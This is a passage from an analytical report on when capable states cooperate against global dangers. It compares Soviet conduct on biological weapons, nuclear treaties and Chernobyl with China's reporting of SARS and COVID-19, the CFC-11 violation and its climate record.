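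### Why Moscow expanded the programme

The decision to expand the biological weapons programme is harder to explain than the decision to keep it secret. In the late 1960s the programme was making little progress, and some Soviet officers wanted to close it because nuclear weapons seemed to have made it unnecessary. Zilinskas's explanation of the expansion is partly a reconstruction, since the military's records remain classified and most of the witnesses came from Biopreparat, whose staff did not attend high-level meetings.

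He describes Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist with access to the leadership, as important in changing the outcome. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up and expected to get it by presenting the new biology as a military necessity. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered him the most influential advocate of the expansion.

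Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the armed forces and found one in Smirnov. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, usually left such questions to the defence ministry, and very few people had the clearance to know about the programme, let alone object to it. The generals also habitually copied American technology and worried about a war with the United States or China.

Many people in the programme believed the Americans were cheating. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists at secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, but complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the truth but did not necessarily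 pass it on.

American agencies gave Moscow some reason for suspicion. The FBI and the US Army had been using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence about American weapons, and after Nixon's announcement they sent false messages that a secret offensive programme was continuing. Washington stopped the deception in mid-1971, after the White House and the CIA learned of it. Leitenberg doubts that it affected the Soviet decision. The Central Committee documents he cites never mention it, though they date from 1986 to 1992, and the former officials and scientists he interviewed gave him no reason to think it had mattered. If he is right, fear of American cheating helped to motivate scientists and persuade sceptical generals but was probably not the main reason for the expansion.

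### Sverdlovsk and the long denial

In April 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, which the wind carried over part of the city and six villages. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* puts the death toll between 66 and 300. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but the truth did not come out until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

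By then a defector had exposed the wider programme. According to Leitenberg, the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain in late October 1989. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied its existence to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. He had approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale it back gradually, so he may have hoped to shrink it without ever admitting to it.

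Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their posts. Later that year Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological facilities to visits. Its negotiators then drew out the talks, which ended in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Foreign aid for converting civilian sites had better results, because it gave outsiders access to them and assurance that the work there had become legitimate.

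### Nuclear agreements and how each side checked them

The Soviet Union had a better record on nuclear arms, although its early agreements required little sacrifice. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to set up the hotline, a direct communications link. It cost almost nothing and did not limit either country's weapons. But both had good reason to want it, because messages during the crisis had taken hours to arrive. The Soviet government used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

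The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, ended Soviet, American and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. These tests spread fallout and were the easiest to detect from a distance. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

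The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, about six weeks after the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. Each side could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Moscow broadly kept to the launcher limits, but these still allowed each side to put more warheads on its missiles, so compliance restricted Soviet forces less than it might seem. The US Senate never approved a second SALT agreement, signed in 1979. Both governments said they would observe its limits anyway, but the United States abandoned them in 1986.

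The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required much more. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Soviet and American inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the gates of a missile factory in each country around the clock. A government planning to cheat would have found these terms much harder to accept than an unverified promise. Gorbachev also had selfish reasons to agree. He wanted to reduce military spending, and the treaty removed American missiles from West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

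Moscow broke the ABM Treaty even though the violation was easy to see. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space. They admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

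Moscow took six years after the radar was detected to admit the violation, but the United States could keep raising the issue because both sides knew the radar existed. Moscow may have chosen the site more for convenience than for missile defence, since building further north would have been slower and more expensive. That would still mean it was willing to break a treaty openly to save time and money.

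### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 was as embarrassing to Moscow as the Sverdlovsk accident, but its fallout crossed the Soviet border. On 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactive material that had come from outside their plant. The Soviet government issued a short statement that evening. It had begun evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat the day before but had not warned other countries.

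Moscow became much more open over the following months. In August Soviet experts gave an unusually detailed report to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, although they put too much of the blame on the plant's operators rather than the reactor's design. In September the Soviet Union signed the new Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a government to inform other countries if an accident could send significant radiation across their borders. The convention lets governments choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

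Moscow had already failed to conceal Chernobyl, so it gave up little secrecy under the convention. The convention was still useful cooperation, because a warning that arrives hours earlier can help people avoid radiation. After Sverdlovsk, where no foreign instrument had detected the release, Moscow kept up its cover story for 13 years.

### What explains the differences?

| Case | Soviet interest | Could outsiders check? | Soviet conduct |
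|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Fewer imported cases, prestige | Largely, through vaccine deliveries | Donated vaccine for two decades |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Matching a feared rival, funding for science | Hardly at all | Signed, then expanded its programme |
| SALT launcher limits | Limiting American forces | Yes, by satellite | Broadly complied |
| ABM Treaty | Avoiding a costlier radar site | Yes, by satellite | Broke it, then admitted doing so |
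| INF Treaty | Lower costs, removal of American missiles | Yes, by inspection | Destroyed its missiles |
| Chernobyl | Avoiding embarrassment, then repairing its reputation | Yes, through fallout | Delayed, then accepted a duty to notify |

Self-interest played a part in every case, but it is too flexible to explain much by itself. The biological programme can be described as serving Soviet security, but it served Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and their institutions much more clearly. Its weapons could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, and some Soviet officers thought the programme useless.

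The smallpox campaign, like the biological weapons programme, depended on specialists working with little supervision from political leaders. The health officials in the campaign wanted to end a disease, while the weapons scientists and officers wanted a large military programme. An outsider trying to predict what a capable state will do therefore needs to know who controls the policy and what they gain from it, as well as what the leader has said.

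Detectability fits the cases better. Moscow committed its worst violation where other countries had almost no means of checking, and accepted its most demanding agreement when inspectors were there to verify it. Gorbachev's record is the most useful comparison because the leader is also the same in both cases. In the same year, he signed the INF Treaty and approved the secret decree that scaled back the biological programme without revealing it. Inspections could show that he was destroying missiles, but opening the biological sites would have exposed more than a decade of lying about a treaty violation. The military was also misleading him at the time, and he was later losing political control.

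But the inspections may not have caused the better conduct. Governments tend to accept inspectors when they already intend to comply and to refuse them when they want to keep the option of breaking the agreement. Gorbachev may have agreed to INF inspections because he had already decided to give up the missiles. Moscow may have preferred a biological treaty without on-site checks because it planned to violate the treaty, although Washington also agreed to remove the checks. Krasnoyarsk also shows that a state may break an agreement even when it can expect others to notice.

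Fear that a rival is cheating can also lead a state to continue a weapons programme, as in the stag hunt. Satellites could reduce this fear about missile launchers, but it was much harder to prove that no American laboratory was working on biological weapons. Soviet officials who wanted to keep their own programme had no reason to look for proof. Verification has to convince people inside the other government, some of whom may benefit from not believing it.

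The Soviet record disproves the claim that a capable state will always cooperate against a global danger, since one clear counterexample is enough. We cannot infer from it how often capable states fail to cooperate, or how much each cause contributed, because the cases are few and the causes overlap. Leaders and circumstances also changed between 1958 and 1991, and Soviet biology was much weaker than Soviet rocketry. We know only about the violations that satellites, defectors or later governments revealed.

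The Soviet case alone cannot show that authoritarian rule was to blame for the secret biological weapons program. Authoritarian rule probably made the secrecy easier, since no free press or independent legislature could investigate. The United States renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, but it had already concluded that they had little military use, so it gave up less than it seems. A better test of whether regime type matters would compare how democracies and authoritarian states behaved when they badly wanted a weapon and expected nobody to find it.

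### After New START

The system of nuclear limits and inspections that began in the Cold War has since collapsed. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, as its terms allowed, to build missile defences. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. The last remaining agreement, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

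Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to its limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement in force, which left no binding limit on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Drafts of AI treaties borrow from nuclear agreements like New START, whose inspections stopped almost six years before its limits ended.

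The United States has wanted China to join any new talks on nuclear limits, and China has refused. It argues that Russia and the United States should first make deep cuts because their arsenals are so much larger. In 2025 outside researchers estimated that China had about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each had more than 5,000. China's argument has some merit. A freeze would keep it at a disadvantage, and inspections could reveal enough about a small force to make it vulnerable. But the refusal also leaves China free to continue its rapid build-up, and it would be easier to believe that China was refusing on principle if the build-up had stopped.

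Despite this refusal, China has accepted some forms of nuclear cooperation. Like the United States, it has signed but not ratified the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. It has had an agreement with Russia since 2009 to give notice of missile launches, and it gave the United States some warning before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Such notice reduces the risk of a misunderstanding without limiting the size of China's arsenal, much as the 1963 hotline did for Moscow and Washington.

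## China and disease outbreaks, from SARS to COVID-19

A government that finds a new disease on its territory can warn other countries early or try to control the outbreak before anyone notices. China faced this choice with SARS in 2002 and COVID-19 in 2019. Between the two outbreaks, the same party stayed in power and spent heavily on detecting disease. If greater capacity made a state more open, China should have been much more open in 2019.

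*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a research protocol, points out that how quickly the world hears of an outbreak depends on willingness as well as capacity.

### How China hid SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. Provincial health officials investigated it in January but kept their report secret. On 11 February 2003 they announced 305 cases and five deaths, and China informed the WHO, which had already heard rumours. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

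Inability explains part of the delay. According to *Beyond pilotitis*, a study of digital health systems, the law did not require local governments to report atypical pneumonia, and provinces needed the health ministry's permission to announce an epidemic. *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* adds that data on infectious diseases still had to pass through every level of government to reach Beijing. This had taken 30 to 40 days by post in earlier decades.

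SARS patients in Beijing were plainly being hidden in 2003, which slow paperwork cannot explain. On 3 April, the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said that the city had 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of a single military hospital with 60 patients, seven of whom had died. Military hospitals did not have to report to the civilian ministry, so Zhang may not have known every figure. Jiang wrote to two television stations, which did not use his letter, and *Time* magazine then published his account. Some hospitals reportedly moved patients into ambulances or a hotel when WHO inspectors visited.

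On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed Zhang and the city's mayor, Meng Xuenong. Builders then finished a 1,000-bed hospital outside Beijing in about a week, which later served as a model for hospitals in Wuhan. The outbreak ended by the summer, after infecting 8,096 people worldwide and killing 774. China's capacity had hardly changed during April. Its leaders became more open because a surgeon had made concealment impossible, much as Soviet leaders did when fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden.

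### Better reporting systems and a new duty to report

*Communicable disease control in China* describes SARS as a humbling experience that forced the government to reform disease control. On 1 January 2004, a national system went online that lets hospitals and clinics report 37 diseases within 24 hours of diagnosis. *Beyond pilotitis* calls it the largest system of its kind in the world. By 2013 it covered every county-level disease control centre, according to *Integrated health surveillance and early warning systems in China*, and the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) had added automatic alerts.

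SARS also hastened a revision of the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on reporting outbreaks. The old version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 2005 version, in force since 2007, covers any event that may become a public health emergency of international concern. It obliges a government to do three things:

- Notify the WHO of such an event within 24 hours of assessing it.
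- Keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, including laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and conditions that affect the spread of the disease.
- Reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks about a report it has received from another source.

A government must notify the WHO of an event if at least two of these are true: the event is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. A single case of SARS or smallpox always requires notification. The government has 24 hours to notify, but they begin only once it has assessed the event, so a slow assessment also delays the deadline. The WHO cannot punish a government that breaks the rules.

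### The first weeks of COVID-19

The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology prepared for the US Congress, and from two 2020 Associated Press investigations based on leaked documents and recordings, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* and *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days*.

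| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A commercial laboratory tells a Wuhan hospital that a patient has a new coronavirus. A doctor at another hospital reports a family with the same unexplained pneumonia. |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends urgent notices to hospitals, which leak within minutes. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warns his former classmates online. |
| 31 December | Wuhan alerts Beijing and publicly announces 27 cases. |
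| 1 January 2020 | Wuhan closes the Huanan seafood market. Police announce that they have dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors". |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences the virus's genome. |
| 3 January | Police reprimand Li. The National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, forbids laboratories to publish findings without permission. |
| 5 January | A team in Shanghai under Zhang Yongzhen also sequences the genome and tells the authorities. |
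| 11 January | Zhang's team publishes the genome, and government laboratories follow. |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China. |
| 14 January | The head of the National Health Commission privately tells provincial officials to prepare for a pandemic. |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people. Xi Jinping makes his first public comments on it. |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown. |

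The WHO first learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a translated Chinese news story that a user had posted on ProMED, an American website that collects disease reports. It formally asked China for verification the next day. By its own account, China began regularly informing the WHO on 3 January, which would be about a day later than the regulations allow.

### What Wuhan did not tell Beijing

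Wuhan did not hide the outbreak's existence from the central government, but Beijing received very little information about how far it was spreading. The city's health commission published no updates while the local congress met from 6 to 10 January. It then cut its count from 59 cases to 41 and reported no new infections during a provincial congress that ended on 17 January. The commission reported new cases as soon as that congress ended.

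Doctors had suspected since late December that patients were infecting one another. Officials in Wuhan required doctors to report to supervisors before passing information up, and would confirm a case only after a laboratory in Beijing had sequenced the sample. The reprimands discouraged others from speaking up. Dali Yang, a political scientist quoted by the Associated Press, called them "intimidation of an entire profession". The new reporting system could get a case report to Beijing within a day, but it depended on someone being willing to enter the case.

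The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them, though some experts in Beijing blamed Wuhan. In Shenzhen, far from Wuhan, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung found six infected members of one family and said that he told disease control offices at every level, including Beijing. China CDC's internal figures did not include these cases. An international review found that both local and national authorities could have acted more forcefully, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

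Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said he could disclose information only after authorisation. China had replaced the reporting system that SARS had shown to be slow, but a local official still needed permission to warn the public. National television had also reported that police had punished the eight people. By frightening its informants, the central government lost information it could have shared, so it caused some of its own ignorance.

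Li died of COVID-19 in February 2020. A few days later, the party dismissed its top officials in Hubei province and Wuhan. A central investigation later criticised Li's reprimand, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

### What Beijing did not tell the world

Beijing withheld some information. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, a state laboratory, sequenced the genome on 2 January but did not publish it until after Zhang's team published its own sequence on 11 January. In the meantime, scientists in Thailand had a sick traveller from Wuhan but no Chinese sequence to compare with her virus. Commission officials said their order was meant to prevent an accidental release of the pathogen and to have four laboratories check the results. The risk of an accidental release is a sensible reason to control samples, but publishing a sequence carries no such risk.

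Shanghai's health authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after he published. They didn't explain why, so the closure may not have been a punishment, but its timing could have discouraged other scientists.

Another Chinese scientist, Lili Ren, had submitted a nearly identical sequence to GenBank, an American government database, even earlier, on 28 December, according to South China Morning Post's *China delayed publication of Covid-19 gene sequence in early days of pandemic*. The Sun Journal reports that GenBank asked her for technical annotations, received no corrected version and deleted the submission on 16 January. Apparently nobody there realised what it was. Scientists in China were willing to share the genome before their government was.

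The silence from 14 to 20 January, during which more than 3,000 people caught the virus, is harder to excuse. On 14 January, Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that human-to-human transmission was possible and that every region had to prepare for a pandemic. The next day, a senior China CDC official said on television that the risk of sustained transmission between people was low. The commission's instructions to hospitals were marked "not to be publicly disclosed".

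Retrospective Chinese data suggest that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. If growth was steady, cases doubled about every four days, so six days of silence would have let the outbreak roughly triple.

The government's caution had some merit. Ray Yip, who once ran the US CDC's office in China, thought that officials were "doing the right thing" even if they were not saying it, and did not find the delay unreasonable. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist, noted that a false alarm can damage trust in the next one. The secrecy was also incomplete, since a WHO expert said publicly on 14 January that limited spread between people was possible. Beijing kept the warning from its own citizens too, and they had the most to lose. Its motive was therefore probably fear of disorder rather than indifference to foreigners, but other countries still lost time to prepare.

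WHO officials were privately frustrated with China. Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative there, complained in an internal meeting that Beijing was giving the organisation information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. After publishing the genome, China took at least two more weeks to provide detailed patient data. The Associated Press concluded that the WHO praised China in public mainly to coax more information out of it. Tedros's praise on 30 January for China's transparency is therefore poor evidence that China was transparent.

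China was still faster and more forthcoming than it had been over SARS, as the Congressional Research Service acknowledges. China had waited more than two months to report SARS, and foreign laboratories published the first SARS genome five months after the disease appeared. In 2020 scientists everywhere had the new genome within six weeks of the first known cases and could begin designing vaccines. China's added capacity let it identify the virus much faster, but laboratories that could sequence a genome in a few days then had to wait longer than that for permission to publish it.

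Better warning would not have guaranteed a better response. After China's announcement of 20 January, the United States still had nearly two months to prepare for the pandemic, but it used them badly. President Donald Trump dismissed the danger, and his government distributed flawed test kits.

### The dispute over the origin

Sharing records about the virus's origin would have been stronger evidence of willingness to cooperate than sharing its genome, because the origin could embarrass China. Beijing has shared some information. It let in an international mission to study where the virus came from in 2021, and Chinese scientists tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan and found no sign of infection before December 2019. Chinese institutes also briefed the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a WHO panel of 27 experts.

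The panel's report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), found that most of the available scientific evidence favoured natural transmission from animals, possibly through a species sold at the Huanan market. It found no scientific support for deliberate manipulation of the virus. But the panel could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because it lacked most of the information needed to judge. In its news release on the report, the WHO (2025) listed what China had not shared:

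- Hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients.
- More detailed information about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets.
- Information about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories.

China's National Health Commission replied that the report contained "false information based on subjective speculation" and made groundless demands, according to *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025), an article by the state broadcaster CGTN. The commission said that China had shared its data "without reservation" and that the panel had reached no conclusion contrary to the 2021 joint study by the WHO and China. Neither claim is persuasive. The WHO's requests were specific and remain unmet, and the joint study called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", whereas the panel found that nobody can tell whether one occurred.

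China's refusal to open its records should barely change estimates of whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. A government hiding an accident would refuse, but so might one that wanted to protect its wildlife trade from blame or objected to foreign inspectors on principle. The refusal is better evidence that China will not accept outside scrutiny when the findings might hurt it. Some evidence may also be impossible to recover, because workers disinfected the market and investigators apparently took no samples from live animals there before it closed.

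Chinese scientists have sometimes shared more data later. In early 2023, a China CDC team posted genetic data from market swabs taken three years earlier. The team removed the data when foreign researchers began to analyse them, then released them again with a paper that spring. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* urged the release of all such data.

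Besides China, the WHO had asked Germany and the United States for information, including data behind government reports on the origin of COVID-19, and it did not receive everything it needed from the three countries. Four people, including SAGO's Chinese member, asked not to be listed as authors of its report. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, 23 of the panel's original members repeated that they could not be certain of the origin without more data.

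### The end of zero-COVID

Until late 2022, China kept COVID-19 much rarer than most large countries did. Officials could test a city of ten million in days and confine its residents for weeks. The government abandoned most of these controls on 7 December 2022, after protests in several cities and outbreaks that the controls were failing to stop. In late January 2023, China CDC's chief epidemiologist estimated that about 80 per cent of the population had caught the virus.

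The government had almost three years to prepare for this wave and had shown that it could keep millions of people indoors. Yet at the end of November only about 40 per cent of people over 80, who were among the most likely to die, had received a booster dose, and regulators had not approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for general use. Pharmacies ran out of fever medicine.

This was partly a matter of priorities, since early vaccination had concentrated on working-age adults and local governments had spent huge sums on testing. But vaccinating the elderly also requires a different kind of capacity than enforcing a lockdown does, because nervous old people and their doctors have to believe that the vaccine is safe. A state's success at one of these tasks is therefore only weak evidence that it can do the other.

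Reporting did not become more honest either. The National Health Commission stopped publishing daily case counts on 25 December. On 14 January, after weeks of reporting only a few dozen deaths, officials announced nearly 60,000 hospital deaths since 8 December. Most estimates by outside researchers are between one and two million excess deaths. Any estimate for China is uncertain, but deaths at home alone cannot explain the gap between these estimates and the official count.

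### Vaccines and the unfinished pandemic treaty

China helped other countries more by making vaccines than by sharing statistics. Its government says it supplied more than two billion doses to over 120 countries. In 2021, when rich countries were buying most of the Western supply and India had suspended exports, many poorer countries could get few other vaccines. Chinese vaccines were less effective against infection than the mRNA ones but protected well against severe disease, especially after a third dose.

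China sold most of these doses, however, whereas the Soviet Union gave its smallpox vaccine away. China also had few cases at home in 2021, so it gave up less by exporting vaccine than a country with full hospitals would have. The exports saved lives whatever the motive, but they are only moderate evidence that China will make sacrifices for others.

China also supported the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted on 20 May 2025. That week China promised the WHO $500 million over five years. The agreement aims to speed up the sharing of dangerous pathogens and to distribute the resulting vaccines and drugs more fairly, but member states left the hardest part, the rules on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to a later annex.

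KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (September 2026) described the dispute over the treaty's annex. Richer countries want laboratories to upload pathogen data quickly to a database that scientists can easily use. Poorer countries had to wait for vaccines in 2021, so they want guarantees that they will get products made with their data. Some want to restrict the database to users who sign contracts with the WHO. China has interests on both sides, because it may well discover the next pathogen and it has a large vaccine industry.

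Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Another round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and governments now hope to adopt the annex in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until the annex is adopted (Hindustan Times, *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*). China's support has therefore committed it to very little so far. Even a finished agreement would not let WHO inspectors enter a laboratory or market without the government's consent.

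### The American withdrawal from the WHO

The United States has gone further and left the WHO. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. His government also rejected 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations (*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty).

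In his order, Trump blamed the WHO for mishandling COVID-19 and giving in to political pressure from its members. He also complained that the United States paid far more than China, which has over four times as many people. The complaint about money had some basis, and Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would lead us to expect it from the largest member of any alliance. But Washington could have bargained for lower dues or cut its voluntary contributions without leaving. The United States has some of the world's best laboratories and epidemiologists, so it did not leave for lack of capacity.

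The American withdrawal from the WHO, made openly and with a year's notice, differs from staying in the organisation and withholding data, because other countries could at least plan for it. An outbreak in the United States would probably still become public quickly, since doctors, journalists and state health departments do not need the federal government's permission to speak. The loss of American money may matter more for outbreaks elsewhere. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, leaving it less to spend on finding diseases in countries that cannot easily find them alone.

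## China and the United States on ozone and climate

Progress on both ozone depletion and climate change depends on the combined effort of all countries, so each country is tempted to free ride. Governments have largely solved ozone depletion but are far from solving climate change. China and the United States had ample capacity to act on both.

### How the Montreal Protocol makes compliance pay

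Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

The United States had selfish reasons to join. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than giving up CFCs would cost, even if no other country acted, and American chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously in 1988. China and India stayed out at first, since cheap refrigeration mattered more to them. The treaty's members gave such countries two reasons to join:

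- Payment: poorer countries got extra time, and from 1991 a Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance, covered their added costs. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants.
- Trade restrictions: members stopped trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country $100 million and bring it only $40 million in benefits, so it refuses. If the Montreal Protocol's fund pays $80 million of the cost, the country gains $20 million by joining. If staying out would also lose it $50 million in exports, joining leaves it $70 million better off than refusing. These figures are invented, but the protocol did use both incentives. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and China officially stopped nearly all CFC production in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline.

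### An unexpected rise in CFC-11

Scientists can check the world's CFC emissions without anyone's permission. Sunlight destroys roughly 2 per cent of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so the amount would fall at about that rate if emissions stopped. Old foam and appliances still leak some, but the leaks should shrink with time. NOAA, the American government's atmospheric science agency, reported that the amount fell by only 0.4 per cent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017 (NOAA 2021), so new emissions were replacing most of what sunlight destroyed. American scientists announced in 2018 that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

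In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan record higher CFC-11 levels when the wind brings polluted air. The researchers used weather data to model where that air had come from and how much CFC-11 its source had released. They found that emissions had grown mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chemistry World reported that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

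Two years later, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, showed that the region's emissions had fallen again. NOAA gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Source of CFC-11 | 2008–12 | 2014–17 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |
| Whole world | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |

Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China rose and fell in a similar way to CFC-11 emissions, which is good evidence that factories were making new CFC-11. The two chemicals were carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside it. CFC-11 emissions alone would not prove new production, since demolishing old buildings could also release the gas.

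Nobody has located the rest of the global increase, because the monitoring network has gaps. The damage will also continue after production stops. By 2019, products in eastern China contained an estimated 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, about five times the region's peak annual emissions, and much of this extra CFC-11 will leak out over the coming decades.

### Could Beijing have stopped it sooner?

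Makers of insulating foam had a financial reason to break the ban on CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that Chinese foam makers were using it, though the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* cautions that atmospheric measurements cannot identify the industry responsible.

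The violation may have been a failure of local control. Illegal producers could be small and easy to move, and a county official might value the jobs they provided. Beijing had little to gain from them, since it had accepted money to end production. The Conversation (2019) noted that the authorities had found and closed some illegal plants over several years. If local officials concealed others, Beijing could have reported in good faith that production had ended.

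It is harder to believe that the government was doing its best. The trade lasted about five years and must have used tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, which comes largely from chemical plants that the state already supervised. In Wuhan, police took two days to deal with eight people for spreading rumours about a new disease. Reading chat messages takes different skills from inspecting workshops, but the contrast suggests that the state gave more attention to rumours than to the trade.

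After the 2018 announcement, China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand companies and tightened its checks on carbon tetrachloride. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen by two-thirds from their 2014–17 level. It looks as if China could have acted earlier but waited until foreign scientists had embarrassed it.

The timing does not fit that account perfectly. Park and colleagues' evidence on the related chemicals suggests that production fell during 2017 and 2018, so some of the decline may have come before the May 2018 announcement. Beijing was running a national campaign against polluting factories in 2017, which might have closed some CFC producers.

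Both explanations are probably partly right. Beijing could have narrowed the gap in its local control, but it gave the problem little priority until other countries noticed. The episode is mildly encouraging about China as a treaty partner, because China corrected a violation that outsiders could measure. But compliance required little sacrifice, because substitutes existed, the fund had paid for the conversion, and the illegal producers were not powerful companies that Beijing needed.

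### China's clean energy and its climate target

Carbon dioxide emissions are much harder to cut than CFC emissions, because coal, oil and gas still power most of the world's economy. The Paris Agreement of 2015 also has weaker incentives than the Montreal Protocol. Each country sets its own target, and there is no penalty for missing it or for staying out of the agreement.

China produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), or about 12.2 billion tonnes this year. It is also installing clean energy faster than any other country. WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) reports official figures of 1.33 billion kilowatts of solar capacity and 0.71 billion of wind at the end of October. Myllyvirta's *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since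 Covid* (2026) records that electric vehicles made up 67 per cent of passenger car sales and half of heavy truck sales in September.

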